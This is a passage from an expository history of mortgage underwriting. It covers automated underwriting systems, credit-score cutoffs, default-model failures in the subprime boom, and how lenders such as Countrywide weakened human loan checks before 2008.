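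The new rules appear to have mainly helped young people with some college education, whose incomes were low but likely to rise. After 1994, homeownership rose sharply among households headed by someone aged 25 to 29 who had attended college, but barely changed among households headed by someone of the same age who had not. Many of these buyers would probably have bought a home eventually, and the new rules let them buy sooner.

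In the 2000s, by contrast, mortgages grew by about the same proportion at every income level. Foote and colleagues argue that looser income limits should mainly help the people those limits had held back, whereas a widespread belief that house prices will rise leads everyone to borrow more. They conclude that optimism about house prices, not the 1990s change in underwriting, drove the boom of the 2000s.

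Foote, Loewenstein and Willen tested the effect on prices directly in the first version of their paper, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (2018). They point out that easier credit need not raise house prices if landlords can sell rented homes to people who now qualify for a mortgage. Something like this happened. Until the early 1990s, more homes moved from owners to renters each year than the other way round. By 1997 to 1999, about 247,000 more homes a year were moving from renting to owning than back.

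Foote and colleagues also compared neighborhoods within the same city. If looser limits had pushed up prices, homes in low-income ZIP codes should have risen in price faster than homes in richer ones, because previously excluded buyers would look there. Relative prices stayed flat until 2002. Prices then rose faster in cheaper neighborhoods, but they did so again after 2012, when credit was tight. Foote and colleagues suggest that buyers turn to cheaper areas whenever housing in general becomes expensive. The 2019 version of the paper leaves out both tests.

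### Where the two accounts differ

One disagreement is about how quickly lenders adopted automated underwriting. Most adoption came during and after the refinancing boom of 1998. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, Foote and colleagues assumed instead that lenders adopted the technology as soon as it came out, so prices should have responded in the mid-1990s. An effect that grew as adoption spread would fit the path of national house prices better.

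Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that loans grew at all income levels, and no more for low-income borrowers than for others. A limit on the ratio can also constrain higher earners, because they want bigger houses. If Johnson and Tzur-Ilan are right, comparing poor neighborhoods with rich ones could not have detected the effect, because prices would have risen in both.

This answers the neighborhood test well, but the finding behind it is imprecise. The margin of error on the difference between the lowest- and highest-income borrowers is wide enough to include an effect twice as large for the poorest group. The study also stops in 1996, while the relationship that Foote and colleagues measured kept weakening into the early 2000s. Credit may have expanded for everyone, but somewhat more for the poorest borrowers.

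The two papers disagree less about the 2000s than their conclusions suggest. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan claim only that the systems could have played some role in the early stages of the boom. Foote and colleagues say the technology may have let the boom grow by helping optimistic borrowers and lenders act on their beliefs, and suggest the system may have worked "too well". Neither paper treats the software as the main cause of the boom. Based on the local evidence, the new rules probably raised house prices somewhat in the mid-1990s, before most lenders had adopted them.

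### A change of policy inside a software tool

Lenders that chose Desktop Underwriter in 1995 got a faster way to apply rules they already knew. Around 1997, the software began to apply rules much like Loan Prospector's. Lenders did not need to decide for themselves that their customers could safely carry more debt, because the new policy came with software they already used. Desktop Underwriter was also eventually allowed to approve higher debt-to-income ratios than human underwriters could. In 2018, according to Foote and colleagues, underwriters could exceed Fannie Mae's 36 percent ceiling only for borrowers with strong credit and savings, and then only up to 45 percent. The limit for loans approved through Desktop Underwriter was 50 percent.

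When many lenders share a system, a change in its rules reaches all of them at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tested whether this made house prices in different counties move together. For each pair of counties, they used 1993 market shares to calculate how much different lenders in the two counties relied on the same system. They also measured how closely the counties' annual price growth matched over five-year periods. After 1994, prices moved more closely together in counties linked by Loan Prospector. Links through Desktop Underwriter made no difference from 1994 to 1998. They showed an effect only when the analysis also included the years to 2003, which fits the later change in Desktop Underwriter's rules.

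The effect was small, with a one standard deviation increase in the link through Loan Prospector raising the correlation by about one percentage point. Five years of growth is also not much data for measuring a correlation. But the study counted only links among the first few lenders, and many more joined later.

Two later studies show more directly how shared underwriting software affects lending. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a policy change that removed restrictions on some applicants in a major automated underwriting system. More of them got mortgages, with no noticeable increase in credit risk. García and Garriga (2026), in *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, examined 30 million applications and found that the denial rate jumps by 7.5 percentage points at a debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent, but only with Fannie Mae's software. They estimate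 that this threshold prevents $7.7 billion of conventional lending a year and pushes 40,000 households into more expensive loans.

An underwriter reviewing individual loans in 1998 could not have seen the effect on house prices. She could reasonably have approved a borrower with a debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent, an excellent credit record and a year's savings, and then a hundred more like that one. The effect came from thousands of such approvals at many lenders, and it would have appeared in her files only as slightly higher purchase prices, supported by appraisals based on other recent sales.

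A lender that checked its model against repayments would probably have missed the combined effect too. While prices are rising, a borrower in trouble can sell the house and pay off the loan, so looser rules can look safer than they are. Detecting the effect required data from many lenders and a group that still used the old rules. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal agencies had much of the data, but the comparison group was disappearing. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan end their study of lending in 1996 because Desktop Underwriter adopted similar rules soon afterward, leaving no group on the old rules for comparison.

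## Why scores and default models misjudged risk in the subprime boom, 2000 to 2008

The looser rules of the 1990s applied to loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. After 2000 a second market grew quickly for subprime mortgages, which lenders made at higher interest rates, mostly to people with weak credit records. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) cites trade figures showing that subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. By then about eight in ten subprime loans went into securities (Belsky and Richardson, 2010, *Rebuilding the Housing Finance System After The Boom and Bust*). Almost none of these securities had a guarantee from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal agency. Investors who never saw a borrower's file relied on credit scores and default models, and their losses far exceeded what the models had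 predicted.

### How a screening tool became a way to set prices

Before credit scores, the market graded mortgages by letter, from A for prime loans down to D. Lenders applied the grading rules differently, so "one lender's 'A-' looked a lot like another lender's 'B'", according to analysts quoted by Poon. An investor comparing two pools of B loans could not be sure they carried the same risk.

Poon traces how the FICO score replaced the letters. Fair, Isaac first planned a separate score for mortgages, calculated from reports that combined several credit bureaus' records. But brokers eager to close a loan could get entries on these merged reports changed by hand. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knew this and would not buy loans underwritten with such a score. Freddie Mac instead adopted the existing score that the bureaus calculated from their own files, which brokers could not edit.

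The score then spread to private securities through the rating agencies, which tell investors how risky a security is. Standard & Poor's (S&P) worked with Freddie Mac to test Loan Prospector on subprime loans, and around 1996 it introduced LEVELS, a program that estimated a loan pool's risk by assessing each loan. S&P also offered to validate other companies' underwriting software. A developer sent S&P a random sample of 10,000 to 15,000 loans from three years of lending, plus 1,000 bad ones. S&P compared the software's predictions with the loans' actual outcomes and with competing systems' results. The developer had to promise not to change the software without telling S&P.

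S&P used the FICO score in these tests, so developers had good reason to build it into their systems. In 1998, half of prime mortgages and 30 percent of nonprime ones had a credit score in their underwriting data. By 2003, virtually all did. The tests were a fairly demanding form of system-level review, but S&P judged each system on loans lenders had made to borrowers in earlier years.

Poon argues that credit scores moved lenders from "control-by-screening", in which they reject everyone below a set standard, to "control-by-risk", in which they offer different terms to different grades of borrower. In a hypothetical example, a lender that used to refuse anyone below 660 might now charge 6 percent interest at a score of 720, 7.5 percent at 660 and 9 percent at 600. The head of one subprime lender, First Franklin, wrote in 1996 that properly priced subprime loans offered "much higher margins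 and reduced risk".

A lender that only wants to turn away the worst applicants needs a score that ranks them correctly by risk, but a lender that charges riskier borrowers more also has to know how many borrowers at each score will default. If it charges enough to cover 8 defaults in every 100 loans and 16 borrowers default, it loses money even if the score ranked them all correctly.

This account explains how investors became able to trade subprime loans, but it does less to explain why they wanted so many. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) points to a surge in investor demand at a time when the US Treasury had stopped issuing 30-year bonds.

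### Loans on either side of 620

In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told underwriters to be cautious about scores below 620. Keys and colleagues realized that this threshold could help show whether lenders became careless about loans they expected to sell. A borrower who scores 621 is hardly safer than one who scores 619. But if investors prefer loans to borrowers who score 620 or above, the lender is more likely to be stuck with the 619 borrower's loan, so it has more reason to investigate that borrower. If investigation prevents defaults, loans just below 620 should default less often than loans just above it.

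They tested this on more than a million subprime home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006, all of which lenders had sold into private securities. Their main results concern low-documentation loans, for which the borrower did not have to prove her income. A lender could still question such a borrower and learn what economists call "soft information", meaning facts that are hard to document or verify, such as whether her job seems secure. A credit score or loan-to-value ratio is "hard information", which the lender can pass on to an investor.

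On average, the data contained about 110 percent more low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. Interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and neighborhood incomes were about the same on both sides. Yet the loans just above 620 defaulted about 20 percent more often within two years, a difference of roughly one percentage point. For loans made in 2006, the estimated gap was 4.4 percentage points and the average default rate was 15.5 percent.

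The number of loans with full documentation jumped similarly at a score of 600, but defaults did not differ significantly on either side of that score. This fits the explanation, because a lender that has proof of income and savings gains less from asking further questions. Keys and colleagues concluded that being able to sell loans easily had made lenders less careful.

### Where the cutoff came from

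Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue instead that a lender would use a cutoff even if it kept every loan, because a careful review costs about the same for every applicant but prevents more losses among risky ones. Suppose a review costs $400, catches one in five of the people who would default, and saves $50,000 for each one it catches. It saves an average of $500 per applicant when the chance of default is 5 percent, but only $300 when the chance is 3 percent. The lender breaks even at 4 percent, so it should review only applicants whose risk is higher than that. Right at the cutoff, unreviewed loans will default at 4 percent and reviewed ones at about 3.2 percent. This is the same pattern as in the subprime data, even though the lender in this example sells no loans to investors.

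Bubb and Kaufman trace the 620 cutoff to the guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave lenders. Fannie Mae had found that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Bubb and Kaufman also think Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector probably contained the cutoff, which would have made an applicant with 619 more likely than one with 620 to go to a human underwriter. They could not confirm this because the code is proprietary.

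Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what share of loans lenders sold on each side of the 620 credit score cutoff. Keys and colleagues had data only on sold loans, so they could not calculate this share. If lenders make 100 loans just below the cutoff and sell 90, and make 154 just above it and sell 139, the number sold jumps by more than half even though lenders sell about 90 percent of the loans on both sides.

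Bubb and Kaufman found roughly this pattern in data that included the loans lenders kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the number of loans jumped by about 54 percent at a credit score of 620. The default rate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 14 percent, but the share sold rose by only about half a point. Among low-documentation loans, the default rate jumped by 5.9 points by one estimate, while the share sold was, if anything, slightly lower above the cutoff.

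The share of loans sold clearly rose at a credit score of 620 only among "jumbo" loans, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy. The increase was about 5 percentage points. Bubb and Kaufman interpret this as caution by private buyers, who left more of the loans below the cutoff with lenders to give them a reason to review those loans properly.

The two sides also disagree about Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending in the early 2000s and soon weakened them. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in loans at a credit score of 620 almost vanished while the strict laws were in force and returned afterward. They attribute this to investors' reluctance to buy loans from those states. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly. They found no fall in the share of loans sold in either state, though they had little data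 for those years.

Keys and colleagues later objected that private investors and the two government-sponsored companies bought in separate markets, and that combining the two markets had hidden the jump in sales. In a 2011 version of their paper, Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that lenders were still using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down, which is hard to explain if private investors' preferences were the only reason for the cutoffs.

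Bubb and Kaufman better explain where the cutoff came from, but selling loans may still have affected how carefully lenders made them. The published version of their paper (2014) concludes only that score cutoffs cannot be used to measure that effect. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and kept loans and still found that securitization affected screening for low-documentation subprime loans.

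Keys and colleagues argue that the threshold weakened human scrutiny by showing lenders which loans they could easily sell. Bubb and Kaufman argue instead that lenders used it to decide when a person's review was worth paying for. In both accounts, lenders looked less closely at applicants just above 620 and approved more bad loans as a result, so case-by-case review near the cutoff was preventing some defaults.

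That seems to conflict with Freddie Mac's contest in the 1990s, in which underwriters did little better than a coin toss. But the contest did not test how well they found new facts, such as by calling an employer or asking about a gap in income, and the benefit near the cutoff may have come from such checks. Neither study of the 620 cutoff observed what the reviewers did. Both also compare only loans close to a cutoff, so they cannot show how much scrutiny declined over the boom as a whole.

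### When the same facts no longer carry the same risk

Rajan and colleagues argue that a default model can fail because lenders change their behavior after analysts have estimated it. The model uses hard information, such as credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, but lenders also screened the loans in its data using soft information that the data do not record. If lenders stop that screening, borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio become riskier, but the model still predicts the same risk for them.

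In an invented example, 1,000 loan applicants are identical on every fact in the model. Of these, 800 are sound and have a 4 percent chance of default. The other 200 are shaky, perhaps because they are about to lose their jobs, and have a 40 percent chance. In 1999 a loan officer questions the applicants, identifies half of the shaky ones and turns them down. By 2005 the lender sells its loans and no longer asks questions. Brokers notice and bring in more shaky applicants whose scores are just as good.

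| | Sound borrowers | Shaky borrowers | Defaults | Actual default rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer asks questions | 800 | 100 | 32 + 40 = 72 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Nobody asks | 800 | 200 | 32 + 80 = 112 | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| Brokers bring more shaky applicants | 600 | 400 | 24 + 160 = 184 | 18.4% | 8.0% |

The analyst who estimated the model from 1999 loans made no mistake, because its prediction of 8 percent was correct for borrowers whom an officer had questioned. She could not have detected the change in the 2005 data until enough borrowers had defaulted, which can take two years.

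The third row resembles an argument in the published version of the paper (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the facts reported to investors, even if other facts pointed to a worse borrower. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship may stop holding once people change their behavior, including in response to its use.

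Rajan and colleagues tested the argument on subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006, looking first at what determined interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost half by 2006. This suggests that lenders were relying less on other information, although better credit data on subprime borrowers could have contributed to the increase.

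They then estimated a default model from loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold roughly a third of subprime loans, and applied it to later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, and the model's prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low. For loans made in 2006, it was 25.5 points too low. Re-estimating the model with all loans made up to 2005 only reduced the error for 2006 to 15.1 points. By contrast, a model estimated from low-documentation loans made in 1997 and 1998 made almost no error on average for those made in 1999.

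Later research casts doubt on whether securitization was the main reason. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied loans of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. They found that default models could also be very inaccurate for loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared, and that machine learning did not solve the problem. They explain this by changes over time in the link between the facts on an application and what later happens to the borrower, such as a change in the value of her house. Estimating the models on a mix of good and bad years made the traditional ones more stable but did little for the machine-learning method they tested.

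A model's failure is therefore weak evidence by itself that lenders had stopped gathering information about borrowers. Comparing types of loan provides stronger evidence. From 2003 onward, Rajan and colleagues' model made substantially larger errors for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, even though both types were concentrated in largely the same ZIP codes. A local recession or fall in house prices should have affected both. Unless low-documentation borrowers were more sensitive to such shocks, the difference probably reflects something that lenders no longer knew about them.

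### False facts, new combinations and falling prices

The errors came not only from a change in lenders' behavior but also from false data, which would lead even a perfect model to the wrong answer. If the nurse or her broker writes on the form that she earns $10,500 a month instead of $7,500, and nobody checks, her debt-to-income ratio appears to be 30 percent instead of 42 percent. If the appraiser values a $360,000 house at $400,000, her $340,000 loan appears to be 85 percent of the house's value instead of 94 percent.

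Lenders made this kind of error easier as the boom went on by accepting less documentation. In Rajan and colleagues' data, the share of subprime loans with limited or no documentation rose from about 25 percent in 1997 to about 45 percent in 2006. A lender could have corrected the nurse's ratio with one pay stub, but not with a better model. An analyst who later studied the defaults would see only that borrowers with a reported ratio of 30 percent had defaulted more often than expected, and might wrongly conclude that the model gave income too much weight.

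Lenders also combined risks in ways the models' data barely covered. Belsky and Richardson describe how lenders accepted borrowers with past credit problems while loosening other standards and selling loans whose payments could rise sharply. The mortgage scores of the 1990s were based on long-established loan products. A model can use loans with one weakness each to estimate the separate effects of a low score, a tiny down payment and an unproven income, but its estimate for a loan with all three depends on an assumption about how those effects combine. If each weakness makes the others more dangerous, the estimated risk will be too low.

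In *Where Business Models Worked, and Didn't, and Are Most Needed Now* (2012), former Freddie Mac modeler John Straka gives examples of how models misjudged subprime risk. Subprime lenders had traditionally refinanced the mortgages of existing homeowners, but in the 2000s they allowed much smaller down payments and added many financially weak homebuyers. Some models used to evaluate these loans contained little more than a general credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The score was less useful than for prime loans because most subprime borrowers had weak records and it did not distinguish well among them. The models also left out how often a borrower had already refinanced to take out cash. Someone who had done so repeatedly might have been keeping up with payments only by borrowing against the rising value of the house.

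House prices then fell across the country from 2007 to 2009. According to Straka, modelers had simulated declines that large only as extreme and very unlikely cases. He thinks it is fair to distinguish a bad forecast of house prices from a bad model of borrowers. If a model correctly estimates how many people default when prices fall by 30 percent, but its user assumes that prices will rise, the mistake is in the assumption.

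Rajan and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error came from house prices. They gave their model the actual change in each state's prices over the two years after each loan, which nobody could have known at the time, and about half of the error remained. Falling prices also cannot explain the underestimate for loans made in 2004, because national prices did not fall during those borrowers' first two years.

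The remaining half reflects false incomes, untested combinations of risks and any local price falls that a state average hides, as well as lost soft information. These causes are hard to separate because they interact. For example, a false income may lead to a default only once falling prices stop the borrower from repaying the loan by selling the house.

### Could the scores still rank borrowers?

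Straka defends credit scoring mainly on the grounds that it was only meant to rank people by risk, and mostly did. Borrowers with weak credit defaulted more often than those with strong credit before, during and after the crisis. Scores still separated the two groups in the states where house prices and employment fell most, such as Nevada and Florida, though less well. Straka was writing for Experian, a credit bureau that sells scores, and had built scoring models himself, so he had an interest in defending them.

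Evidence from Fair, Isaac is consistent with part of his argument. A company chart that Poon reproduces in *Systemic Risk in Consumer Finance* shows that the share of borrowers with the same score who went bad rose between 2005 and 2007. The OCC had warned banks in 1997 that this could happen even if a score still ranked people correctly. The ranking had an exception around 620, where loans with slightly higher scores did worse, probably because lenders had checked them less closely.

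Straka also disputes that statistical underwriting led lenders to approve the bad loans. Subprime lenders did use automated systems, but these mostly applied traditional rules, and almost none of the lenders used statistical models built on subprime loans. The few such models that had been estimated separated good risks from bad much better than the rules did. Investors and rating agencies, not lenders, used the simplified models that he criticizes.

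The rules themselves had a weakness, because a borrower's grade could rise with the economy and housing market. During the boom, most subprime borrowers' credit scores rose, and lenders moved them into better grades. C and D loans largely disappeared, and the A-minus category grew. The ranking within any one year could still be right, but an A-minus loan in 2006 might go to someone who would have been graded C a few years earlier. Just before the crash, the major buyers of subprime loans and the rating agencies were lowering their forecasts of losses.

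Small errors in those forecasts mattered a great deal because each pool backed several classes of security, and the junior classes took the first losses. Suppose a model predicts that 8 percent of a pool will default and that half of each defaulted loan will be lost. The expected loss is 4 percent, so if the junior classes can absorb 8 percent, the senior class looks very safe. If 18.4 percent default instead, and falling prices raise the loss on each to 60 percent, the pool loses 11 percent and the senior class loses money. Banks also bundled junior classes from many pools into new securities called collateralized debt obligations, and agencies gave large parts of these their highest rating too. Straka cites research showing that slight errors in the assumed default rates, or in how far defaults would occur together, greatly changed these securities' value.

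Straka is probably right that scores continued to rank most borrowers correctly. That was enough for a lender deciding whom to refuse, but not for investors, who had used the scores to help decide what the loans were worth. S&P's validation process should have put it in a good position to notice the problem. It adjusted its LEVELS model in November 2007, raising predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 percent, after several major subprime lenders had already gone bankrupt.

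## What happened to human checks before the crash, 2004 to 2008

Even with default models, lenders depended on people to supply the facts about each loan and to apply the rules meant to keep out bad ones. They still employed underwriters and quality-control staff during the subprime boom, and investment banks hired outside firms to examine samples of the loans they bought. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, blamed human action and inaction, not "computer models gone haywire". Investors discovered that the models had failed too. But evidence from hearings and lawsuits suggests that people assigned to catch bad loans often did catch them, and that their employers or clients went ahead with the loans anyway.

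### Exceptions at Countrywide and Washington Mutual

An exception is a loan that somebody approves even though it breaks the lender's written guidelines. Where software applied the guidelines, an exception amounted to a low-side override. The main example is Countrywide, which became the biggest American mortgage lender before the crash. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and two other executives.

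The SEC's complaint, as summarized in *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki*, alleged that Countrywide had a "supermarket" strategy of widening its guidelines to match any product a competitor offered. By the end of 2006, the guidelines were as wide as they had ever been, and the company was making more and more exceptions even to those. Its exception loans defaulted more often than the rest. According to the SEC, Countrywide would even go outside its own guidelines to match a subprime lender's offer. In a later court filing quoted by the Associated Press (2010), the agency said the "exceptions" culture "started at the top" and that Mozilo had often approved loans that violated company policy.

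The executives denied wrongdoing. HousingWire's *Countrywide CEO says SEC admits investors knew about risky lending* reports that their lawyers argued that stockholders understood the guidelines had widened, and that documents for the company's mortgage securities described the riskier loans. This argument doesn't address whether the exceptions were sound.

As with other low-side overrides, the higher default rate does not by itself show that people chose the exceptions badly. The alleged reason for the exceptions, that a competitor would approve the same loans, is more damaging. If a loan officer approves a borrower whose debts are too high because she has just inherited money, he is making what the OCC called an informational override. If he approves her because a competitor would, he is acting on very little information about her. A policy of matching competitors also never gives him a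 reason to refuse a loan that the guidelines allow.

Countrywide was not alone in this. Between 2004 and 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Its examiners repeatedly reported high rates of exceptions and errors at Washington Mutual.

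Long Beach is also a rare example of a lender where an internal check stopped loan sales. A review of its lending in the first quarter of 2003 found critical errors in 109 of 271 loans, or 40 percent. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Washington Mutual's legal department then halted all of Long Beach's securitizations until it improved. The subcommittee quotes an assessment that Long Beach's 2003 and 2004 loans performed near the industry average, while the record of its earlier loans was "horrible". The halt may have helped, though one lender's before-and-after record cannot prove it. The lawyers had the power to stop sales and a reason to use it, because regulators doubted that Long Beach could keep its promises to the buyers of its loans.

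### Reviewers whose clients could ignore them

Investment banks that bought loans to turn into securities often paid an outside firm to examine some of the files first. Clayton Holdings, the largest such firm, pioneered the business in 1990, according to *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), a statement by one of its senior vice presidents. Clayton's president from 2006 told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had run the lender Long Beach for about nine months in 2005.

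Clayton's reviewers could reject a loan, but the client could "waive in" the loan and buy it anyway. At a September 2010 hearing covered by HuffPost, the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, questioned Beal about this. She said Clayton checked roughly 10 percent of the mortgages its clients were considering. She acknowledged that, on that basis, one could say Wall Street firms had waived in as many as 1 million loans that Clayton had initially rejected.

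That figure combines two groups of loans. If Clayton reviewed one loan in ten, a total of 1 million implies about 100,000 loans that a reviewer rejected and a client knowingly accepted. The other 900,000 would be loans that Clayton would have rejected if it had reviewed them. The estimate also assumes that the unreviewed loans resembled the reviewed ones. If clients sent Clayton the files that looked riskiest, the true total was lower. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010) reports the company's complaint that analysts had misinterpreted its reports. Even so, clients would have overruled the reviewers they were paying on about 100,000 loans.

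A rejection should have led the client to examine the other 90 percent of the loans more closely or to warn investors. Clayton could not do either. Beal told the Commission that Clayton's reports belonged to its clients, that its work usually ended when it delivered them, and that it did not review what the clients then told investors.

Some reviewers' grades were changed even sooner. The Big Picture's *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013) reproduces a deposition by a reviewer who had checked loans on jobs for the investment bank Bear Stearns. One borrower, about 19 or 20 and just out of high school, had reported an income of $8,500, evidently per month, since the reviewer put it at about $100,000. The reviewer thought this unreasonable for someone who was "not even the owner of a McDonalds". The reviewer usually gave such loans a grade of 2, which "later on down the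 line" became a 1.

This is one person's testimony, but it illustrates how a human check could catch a false income. A model given an income of $8,500 a month would have treated the applicant as well paid, but anyone who compared that figure with his age and job could see that it was probably false.

### Fannie Mae at a "crossroads"

Fannie Mae bought far more loans than its staff could read, so it controlled risk mostly by choosing which kinds of loan to accept. By 2005 it was losing business to private buyers, who were taking large volumes of loans that it had mostly avoided. That June, Tom Lund, who ran its single-family mortgage business, prepared a presentation called "Strategic Crossroads" on how the company should respond.

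Daniel Mudd, Fannie Mae's chief executive before the crash, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in a March 2010 interview that the decision to buy more nontraditional mortgages was part of a "continuum" that for some products had begun in the mid-1990s. He said managers asked how far Fannie Mae was behind the market in a product and why. The company might then buy some of the loans for its own portfolio, study the data, buy more if it liked the results and eventually offer the product to its lenders.

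As an experiment, a small purchase of such loans in 2005 could have shown Fannie Mae little within a year except that lenders wanted to sell them. It could not have shown in time how many borrowers would default once house prices fell.

Executives who later spoke anonymously to journalists said that managers had warned Mudd that lenders were making too many loans that would never be repaid. They spoke after the losses, and some feared lawsuits, so they had reasons to remember the warnings as clearer than they were. At a Commission hearing, Mudd and Robert Levin, formerly the chief business officer, put more weight on competition. Courthouse News' *Ex-Fannie Mae Execs Say Competition Led to Crisis* reports their testimony that the company was struggling to keep up with Wall Street when it began backing risky mortgages. It also had to meet government targets for housing loans.

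Strong competition gave Fannie Mae a reason to take more risk in 2005, but the company still had a reason a couple of years later, when its competitors had retreated and it wanted more business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Fannie Mae's executives then saw a chance to charge higher fees and pay less for loans. A risk manager arguing for caution would have had trouble persuading the business side in either period.

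### The High Speed Swim Lane

The fullest record of a human check being dismantled comes from Full Spectrum Lending, a division of Countrywide. After the subprime market collapsed in 2007, the division switched from subprime loans to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were both tightening their requirements. In August the president of Countrywide Home Loans told all employees that success was "absolutely contingent on our ability to employ rigorous underwriting discipline".

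That same month the division launched a new process called the High Speed Swim Lane, which employees shortened to HSSL and pronounced "Hustle". An executive quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bad Hustle* (2016) remembered "a lot of fanfare". Most of the details below come from *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015), which presented the government's side of the ensuing lawsuit to an appeals court. The defendants disputed many of these details.

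Countrywide still used CLUES, the underwriting software its developers had built in the early 1990s by copying expert underwriters. Before the change, a loan processor typed the borrower's details into CLUES. If CLUES returned "accept", the file went to an underwriter, who checked the details, made sure the borrower had met any conditions, and cleared the loan to close. The new process gave the underwriter's work to the loan processor.

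| Step | Before August 2007 | High Speed Swim Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's details in CLUES | Loan processor | Loan processor |
| Check the details after an "accept" | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Confirm that the borrower has met the conditions | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Clear the loan to close | Underwriter | The same loan processor |

CLUES still assessed the risk of the loan described in the file, and a person was responsible for making sure the description was true. But that person was now checking data she had entered herself. One of the program's guiding principles was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward".

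The division gave many of the loan processors underwriting authority without the basic training that underwriters completed. When it did introduce training on how to review a file, it relaxed the requirements because too few people passed. Yet the processors' tasks included deciding whether an income that the borrower had stated without proof was reasonable. The reviewer on the Bear Stearns jobs had made the same kind of judgment about the teenager.

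The division also suspended its pay penalty for processors whose loans scored badly for quality. From August 1 it paid bonuses for speed and for the number of loans funded, with a target of 30 loans per person each month. Managers ran speed contests and tracked the results. Later the division lowered base salaries, so that bonuses made up more of a processor's income.

Employees told Edward O'Donnell, an executive in the division, that the company seemed ready to "just fund everything and worry about it later". He forwarded this to Rebecca Mairone, the chief operating officer, who ran the program. She replied, "sounds like it may work."

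### What the division's own reviewers found

At Countrywide, reviewers within the division examined loans before funding, and a separate corporate department audited a sample afterward. *Memorandum Order* (Rakoff, 2015), the trial judge's ruling on the defendants' request to overturn the verdict, describes what both found. In the pilot, the division's reviewers rated 41 percent of loans "high risk", meaning they had problems that could make them ineligible for sale if not fixed. Mairone pressed for expansion anyway, and the division extended the program to riskier loans, including those with unproven incomes. That fall the share rated high risk rose above 80 percent. Staff corrected only 5 percent of the errors behind those ratings before funding the loans.

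In November 2007, the division responded by reducing its checks. According to Bharara and colleagues, Mairone ordered that quality reports go only to her and that reviewers stop telling loan processors about their errors. She also suspended coaching visits and dropped the mandatory checklists explaining how to do underwriting tasks. When the chief credit officer mentioned that he had asked quality staff to work on corrections, the division's president, Greg Lumsden, replied that if the division missed its volume targets, "we will not have to worry about QC and QA".

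The corporate auditors reached the program's loans in the first quarter of 2008 and initially rated about 30 percent of the division's loans "severely unsatisfactory", more than twice the rate elsewhere in Countrywide. Lumsden complained that his staff no longer fought such findings hard enough. The division then introduced the "Sprint Incentive" and the "Poker Run", which rewarded employees for getting the auditors to reverse their ratings. In the final reports, the rate was between 4.4 and 9.8 percent.

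At trial, the government's experts estimated that about 43 percent of the program's loans were materially defective. They drew a random sample of 600 loans, and an experienced underwriter reviewed 526 of them. These measures cover somewhat different sets of loans, so they should not match exactly. But the division was paying its staff to lower the figures in the process that produced the lowest ones.

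It is harder to say how much of this damage came from removing the underwriters. A defense expert applied the government's results to other loans from the same division and estimated that 41 percent of those were also defective. The judge excluded that evidence as irrelevant to whether Countrywide had deceived its customers. But it is relevant to whether the old checks had worked, because if loans made with underwriters were almost as bad, those underwriters were catching very little.

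The government replied that the division had extended the same practices to its other branches in December 2007, so underwriters no longer reviewed the comparison loans either. That could explain much of the similarity, but the expansion covers only part of the period, and no court resolved the question. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also found defects in 18 to 25 percent of the loans they sampled from lenders in general. The defect rate for swim lane loans looks clearly higher than that, but the ordinary rate was already high.

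A loan could also be "defective" without the borrower defaulting. In Freddie Mac's contest of the 1990s, underwriters' opinions of which loans were good enough to buy had predicted almost nothing. A government economist put the losses to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at $864 million, using the balance borrowers still owed when they defaulted. That is about 17 percent of the $5.02 billion Countrywide received for the loans. Borrowers took out those loans as house prices were falling across the country, so many would have defaulted under any process.

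### The verdict and the appeal

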